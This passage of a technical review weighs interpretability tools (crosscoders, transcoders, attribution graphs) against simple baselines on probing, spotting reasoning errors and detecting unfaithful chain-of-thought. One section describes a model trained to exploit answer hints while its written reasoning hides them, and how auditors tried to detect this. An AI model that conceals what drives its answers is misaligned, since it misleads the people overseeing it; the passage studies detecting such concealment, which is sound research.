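The researchers selected most of these features for promoting hesitation words, so removing them predictably reduces hesitation. The reverse experiment is more informative. Adding only the template features to the hybrid model gave 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and adding only the hesitation features gave 1.5. Adding both gave 8.2, so the two types work together, as the graph implied. Suppressing the features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

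The researchers report that this method shortens answers less well than existing ones, and its contribution is the explanation. A simpler description may also account for much of the same kind of change. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2026 conference paper, rebuilds the difference between base and reasoning models from steering vectors, each of which triggers one reasoning behaviour, and a classifier that selects when to apply them. It uses SAEs to find the behaviours. The attribution graph for "Wait" is consistent with this, since the hesitation features drew mostly on representations that the base model already had.

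### What simpler comparisons had missed

It is hard to name a finding about a base model and its fine-tuned version that needed a crosscoder. The chat-only features that crosscoders found in Gemma are interpretable and have the expected effects, but the chat SAE and the diff-SAE found more such features with less trouble. A crosscoder revealed that template tokens matter, but researchers then measured their importance by simply swapping activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken's own design also had difficulties in this setting, and in early experiments it produced "mirror" features, which are near-copies of one concept in the two exclusive parts.

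The case for crosscoders is stronger for models with different architectures, where a researcher can't subtract one set of activations from the other. The copyright feature is the best example, because it pointed to a difference the researchers had not suspected and could then confirm by steering. The political features are weaker evidence of discovery, since earlier work had led the researchers to expect them.

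Even the copyright refusals can be seen in the models' answers by anyone who thinks to ask both models for a protected text. The crosscoder helped by suggesting that test. Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly compared their design with other crosscoders, so their results don't show whether a language model that read both models' answers to a wide range of prompts would have suggested the same test.

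## Results on practical tasks against simple baselines

In the tests behind charge 1, researchers gave an SAE and a linear probe the same labelled examples, and the probe usually did at least as well on new ones. Researchers could test a transcoder or an attribution graph the same way, but most studies of the newer methods have compared one dictionary with another, or a dictionary with neurons. One study trained linear probes on the model's activations, but they did so badly that beating them proves little.

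### Probing with transcoder features

Paulo and colleagues ran the sparse-probing test from SAEBench, whose tasks include recognising a text's sentiment or language. Skip transcoders and SAEs scored about the same, with the skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers.

They found this surprising because they think the test suits SAEs better. A sparse probe works well when the features preserve what the activation contains. A transcoder only has to preserve the parts of its input that help predict the MLP's output. If that output doesn't depend on the text's language, the transcoder is unlikely to learn a feature for the language, even though the input contains that information.

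This argument is weaker for the SAEs in this comparison. Paulo and colleagues trained them on MLP outputs, so these SAEs had to preserve only those outputs, not everything in the residual stream. Also, a draw with SAEs is little evidence about charge 1, since SAEs lose to ordinary logistic regression. The main comparison is only between the two kinds of dictionary.

Paulo and colleagues could not apply two other SAEBench tests, on unlearning and concept erasure, to transcoders. Both tests require a dictionary that captures all the information in the residual stream at a position, which transcoders are not designed to do.

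Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sparse probes on transcoder features and on sign-split neurons, using the 113 datasets on which SAEs had failed to beat simple classifiers. They probed every layer of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Neurons scored higher on average in all eight models. The table gives the average AUC at each dataset's best layer for five of those models. A win is a lead of more than 0.005 with a single unit.

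| Model | One neuron | One transcoder feature | 16 neurons | 16 transcoder features | Datasets won (neurons / transcoder / tied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79 / 15 / 19 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83 / 13 / 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70 / 18 / 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87 / 8 / 18 |
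| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83 / 6 / 24 |

The researchers chose the best layer by its score on the test data, which inflates the results on both sides of the comparison. It is also unclear whether they set any of the neurons' activations to zero. The main text says they kept only the most active few, but the caption of one results table calls the neurons dense, meaning that they kept all the activations.

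The difference matters because AUC penalises units that are often silent. Suppose a transcoder feature is active on half of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones. It never raises a false alarm, but its AUC is only

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

because the silent half of the positives ties with the negatives. A dense neuron has some value on every example, and a small but consistent shift can give it a higher AUC than that. So if the neurons were dense, part of their lead may come from the measure.

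The more important gap is that Shabalin and Piotrowski limited every probe to 32 units and reported no logistic regression on the full activation, the baseline that had done so well against SAEs. With enough training data, a regression on all of a layer's neurons should do at least about as well as a probe on 16 of them, since it includes the same information. If a transcoder does worse than a probe on 16 neurons, it would probably do worse than the full regression too.

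### Two-word phrases

The transcoders did win on some of the 113 datasets, and these were consistently the ones that asked whether a text contained a particular two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". They started with a billion tokens of web text, kept phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times, and chose the 1,500 with the highest pointwise mutual information:

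$$\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is high when the words $a$ and $b$ occur together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Each phrase had 3,200 examples. Half contained the phrase, a quarter had the second word without the first, and a quarter had the first without the second. A probe that only detects "security" would therefore misclassify many negative examples.

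Besides computing the AUC, the researchers checked what the best single unit for each phrase responds to in general. They found the passage in a large collection of web text on which the unit was most active, and looked for the phrase there. The AUC ranges below cover the first six layers of each model.

| Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Top passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
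| Gemma-3-4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

The transcoders performed best at every layer. But the paper also reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, which looks like near-perfect detection, without stating how many neurons the probes used. In Gemma-3-4B, single neurons scored well below 0.988 at every layer and groups of eight came close, so the figure probably describes the larger probes.

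A high score from a group of neurons doesn't mean any of them represents the phrase. Suppose one neuron is active on "security" when the previous word was "social", "national" or "public", and another is active on "security" and several related words. Each has an activation of 1 on its triggers and 0 elsewhere. Their sum can be higher on "social security" than on most of the negative examples, although neither neuron is specific to the phrase.

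A single neuron can also score well without being a detector of the phrase. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on "social security", 2 on "security" alone, 1 on "social" alone and 10 on the names of German towns. Its AUC on this test would be 1, because every example contains at least one of the two words and none is about German towns. Someone who looked at its strongest examples would call it a town neuron and would misread it in an attribution graph.

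The 75.6% figure is therefore better evidence than the AUC that some transcoder features represent a single phrase. That figure does not hold for transcoders in general. On Qwen-3-4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had the same AUC as the Matryoshka one, but only 2.6% of its chosen features passed the check. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to how the transcoders were trained.

Some neurons also pass the check. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, it succeeded for 20.1% of phrases with neurons from the model's many small expert MLPs. That is close to the Matryoshka transcoder's result on Qwen and much higher than the result for either dense model's neurons.

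This helps someone reading an attribution graph, who needs nodes with one clear meaning. A narrow feature can still mislead them, as the SAE feature for "living room" did on French text. It doesn't make transcoders useful for finding phrases, since an ordinary text search does that perfectly.

### Attribution graphs as error detectors

An attribution graph could be useful even if its individual features make poor classifiers, because it also records how the features influence one another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the shape of a graph reveals mistakes in a model's written reasoning.

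One study replaced the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with transcoders and had the model solve logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. At the end of each reasoning step, the researchers built an attribution graph, pruned it and reduced it to summary statistics, including the number of active features, the strength of their activations, their influence on the output and the density of the graph's connections. They then trained boosted decision trees to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

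The classifier never used the meaning of any feature, so this success doesn't depend on the features being readable. The AUC scores were:

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph statistics | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best score that needs no training | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

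The scores that need no training come from the model's output probabilities or from how its activations change across layers. Both probes used the average activation over the step, which Zhao and colleagues found slightly better than the activation at the last token.

The linear probes were hardly better than guessing and did worse than simple scores that don't use the model's internals, so this large win over them is only nominally the result that SAE researchers had hoped for. Zhao and colleagues chose the layer for each probe on validation data, and for logic and GSM8K the best layer was the token embedding, before the model has computed anything. A probe on that layer has access to little more than which words the step contains, so the selected probes provide almost no evidence about whether later layers represent the error.

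The data also made a probe hard to train. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 logic steps were wrong, or about 250, and the training set would have about 200 of those. A linear probe on this model has to learn 4,096 weights, so it can easily overfit to so few examples. A short list of graph statistics is easier to learn from, which could be an advantage of the graph. But reducing the activations to a few principal components first would also make the probe easier to train, and Kantamneni and colleagues had included a baseline of that kind in their SAE tests.

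Probes have done better in other studies. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites several in which they predicted whether a statement or an answer was correct, including intermediate answers in reasoning models. These results suggest that the scores near 0.5 reflect a weak baseline rather than missing information in the activations. But the tasks were different, so the results don't prove that a better probe would have matched the graphs.

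The choice of classifier explains little of the graphs' advantage. Logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738. The contribution of the connections in the graph is less clear. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about the graph's structure lowered the AUC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the activation and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.883. Comparison with a classifier that used only the transcoder's activations would show whether tracing the graph was worth the computation.

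On GSM8K, a graph built before the model wrote the step predicted mistakes as well as one built afterwards (0.703 against 0.702), so the classifier may partly detect situations in which the model is likely to fail, rather than the faulty calculation itself. On arithmetic, the later graph was clearly better, which is more consistent with the classifier detecting an error in the computation.

The signal transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best untrained score, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets together restored most of the performance.

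Even on arithmetic, the classifier is not yet accurate enough to be a practical checker. To catch 95% of the errors, it also has to flag 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of arithmetic steps were wrong, so out of 10,000 steps it would catch about 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation to be an everyday verifier, and that they built it to study how reasoning fails.

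Unlike a probe score, the graph showed the researchers a specific feature they could change to correct an error. When evaluating (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used the graph to find a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected a mishandled minus sign by strengthening a multiplication feature.

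The researchers describe these two selected examples as a proof of concept. They report no comparison with suppressing another active feature or asking the model to check its order of operations. The examples show that researchers can use the graph to find a repair, but not that this is the easiest way.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect such cases by comparing the written reasoning with attribution graphs. They used the same Llama model and the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues had released.

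Their detector selects a few tokens in each sentence, prioritizing those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small attribution graph from these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. The detector derives a second vector for the same sentence from the average activation at layer 15. It then measures how much the sequence of graph vectors differs from the sequence of activation vectors. Training increases this difference for reasoning that human annotators marked as unfaithful and decreases it for the rest.

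Shen and colleagues compared the new detector with 11 baselines on four sets of questions. The baselines included random guessing, deliberate changes to the reasoning text, measures based on output probabilities, a language model acting as judge, and the graph classifier by Zhao and colleagues. The new detector did best on all four sets. On questions about common misconceptions, its accuracy was 78%, against 68% for Zhao and colleagues' classifier and 61% for the language model judge. On logic questions, its accuracy was 69%, against 57.5% for the best baseline.

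The detector's lead over the judge is smaller on F1, which combines the share of unfaithful texts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. On the logic questions, the detector scored 60.8 and the judge 59.4. For the other two question sets, algebra and biology, the detector's figures are reversed between the paper's main results and its ablation study, so those results are harder to use.

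None of the 11 baselines was a linear probe on the model's activations, even though the detector already computes the layer-15 activations and trains a small network on them. A classifier using only those activations would show how much the graphs add. When Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes the graphs, accuracy fell by 9 points on logic and 11 on misconceptions. This is evidence that the encoding helps their detector, but it doesn't show that a detector without any graph would do worse. Most of the baselines also weren't trained on the labels, which gives a trained detector an advantage whatever its inputs are.

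Annotators assigned the labels using criteria for observable signs of unfaithfulness. These labels are the best standard available, but matching them doesn't show that the detector has found what the model was computing.

The study's new detector does require less computation than the older graph classifier. It used about half as much memory and completed all four question sets, while the older classifier ran out of memory on two. But a language model can judge this benchmark from the text alone, so any form of circuit tracing remains a complicated way to gain a few points on it.

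### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditing a model for hidden behaviour suits the discovery view, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. Simple methods can also work here, as with Anthropic's steering vector for test awareness.

*Believe it or Not* describes how Singhal and Kumar tried CLTs on a smaller problem of this kind, though they already knew the behavior to look for because they had trained it into the model. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without, and its written reasoning never referred to the hint.

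They then applied Gemma Scope 2 CLTs, trained on the original model, to the altered one. A CLT should reconstruct the altered model poorly wherever training has added computation that the original lacked. The reconstruction error criticized in charge 2 is therefore useful here, because a rise in it suggests that training has added new computation.

The method flagged layers 20 to 23. Singhal and Kumar also found two CLT features that were active on every test prompt in the altered model and never in the original. But the method could not distinguish hint use from harmless changes in answer format. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. An auditor who didn't know about the hints would have learned only that something had changed in the late layers.

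Singhal and Kumar also report that the change in reconstruction error was almost the same for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment. That seems too strong. Suppose the change consists of a general part, common to both conditions, and a part specific to each kind of hint that varies a tenth as much. The correlation would be

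$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

even if the two hint-specific parts were completely unrelated. A correlation of 0.971 is what one would expect from a large change in format alone.

The abstract includes no comparison with a simpler detector. The obvious baseline is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations layer by layer, which would also show where training had the most effect. CLTs would add something only if they showed what the change means, and the hint experiment suggests that reconstruction error is too coarse a measure for that.

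### Steering with transcoder features

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) gave the strongest demonstration that CLT features can control an answer. They automated the grouping of features, which researchers usually do by hand, then used the groups to make Gemma-2-2B answer as if it had been asked about something else.

For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their program runs a handful of related prompts and records where each feature in the graph is active. It groups features that behave similarly, for instance as "Texas" or "say Austin". To change the answer, they suppress the groups for one state and strengthen those for another. A swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer.

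The experiment had two controls. One replaced the labelled features with the same number of random features from the same layers. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, adding them until their combined influence matched that of the labelled features. All three methods allowed a search for the best strength.

| Question type | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
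|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The differences are far too large to come from the number or influence of the features, so the labels must capture something real about what the features do. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups also did about as well as human-labelled ones, succeeding for 40 of the other 49 states compared with 38. Automating the grouping saves useful time, because an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo.

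The experiment also let attention change in response to the intervention, which makes it a harder test than the interventions with frozen attention described earlier. But the success rate counts the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair, and suppressing and strengthening all three types of group together was the best choice in only 15% of cases. Someone using the method would have to find the right combination each time.

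Both controls in the main comparison also consist of CLT features, so they test whether the labels are good but not whether a CLT is the right method for the task. The simple baselines are difference in means and prompting, both of which steered better than SAE features in AxBench. Prompting is the easiest here, since replacing "Dallas" with another city changes the question.

*STR* (2026) builds a comparison with ordinary steering vectors into its method. It trains and freezes a transcoder that replaces part of the model, then uses an existing steering method to find a direction within a fixed set of the transcoder's features. It matches the strength of the intervention to the size of the change that dense baseline directions make. This matters because a weaker intervention usually has fewer side effects, whatever method produced it. The method still needs the same data as an ordinary steering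 vector, so the extra training is worthwhile only if the transcoder reduces side effects, which is the paper's stated aim.

Established methods also did better than the transcoder adapters that Hu and colleagues used to shorten a reasoning model's answers.

### Which baselines are missing

| Study | Task | Baselines reported | Strongest baseline missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Classifying text with a few features | SAEs | Logistic regression on the full activation |
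| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 113 classification datasets | Neurons | Logistic regression on the full activation |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Detecting 1,500 phrases | Neurons | Text search |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finding wrong reasoning steps | Output probabilities, activation changes, linear and neural probes | A probe suited to very few errors |
| Shen and colleagues | Finding unfaithful reasoning | Edited text, output probabilities, a language-model judge, an older graph classifier | A linear probe on activations |
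| Singhal and Kumar | Finding a planted behaviour | None named in the abstract | Subtracting the two models' activations |
| Birardi and Paulo | Redirecting factual answers | Random and influential CLT features | Difference in means (absent from the main comparison) |

The missing baselines would be easy to add to most of these studies. A researcher who builds an attribution graph has already run the model and recorded its activations, so fitting a regularised logistic regression to them would add minutes to an experiment that can take days. Without these baselines, transcoders and graphs have neither passed nor clearly failed the test that SAEs failed on detection. Given the comparison with neurons, there is reason to expect single features to fail it, but the arithmetic result justifies further tests of graphs.

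Attribution graphs could also be useful without competing with probes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses them to explain where a probe's signal comes from. It trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then traces the features that contribute to each probe and compares them with those that contribute to the model's next-word prediction. It also removes, one group at a time, the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the prediction's graph, and in both.

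This could help a practitioner who has an accurate probe and wants to know whether it will keep working on new data. For example, a toxicity probe that draws mainly on features for swear words would probably miss polite threats. The graph would be useful in practice if it revealed this weakness before a test on polite threats did, or if it helped someone train a better probe.
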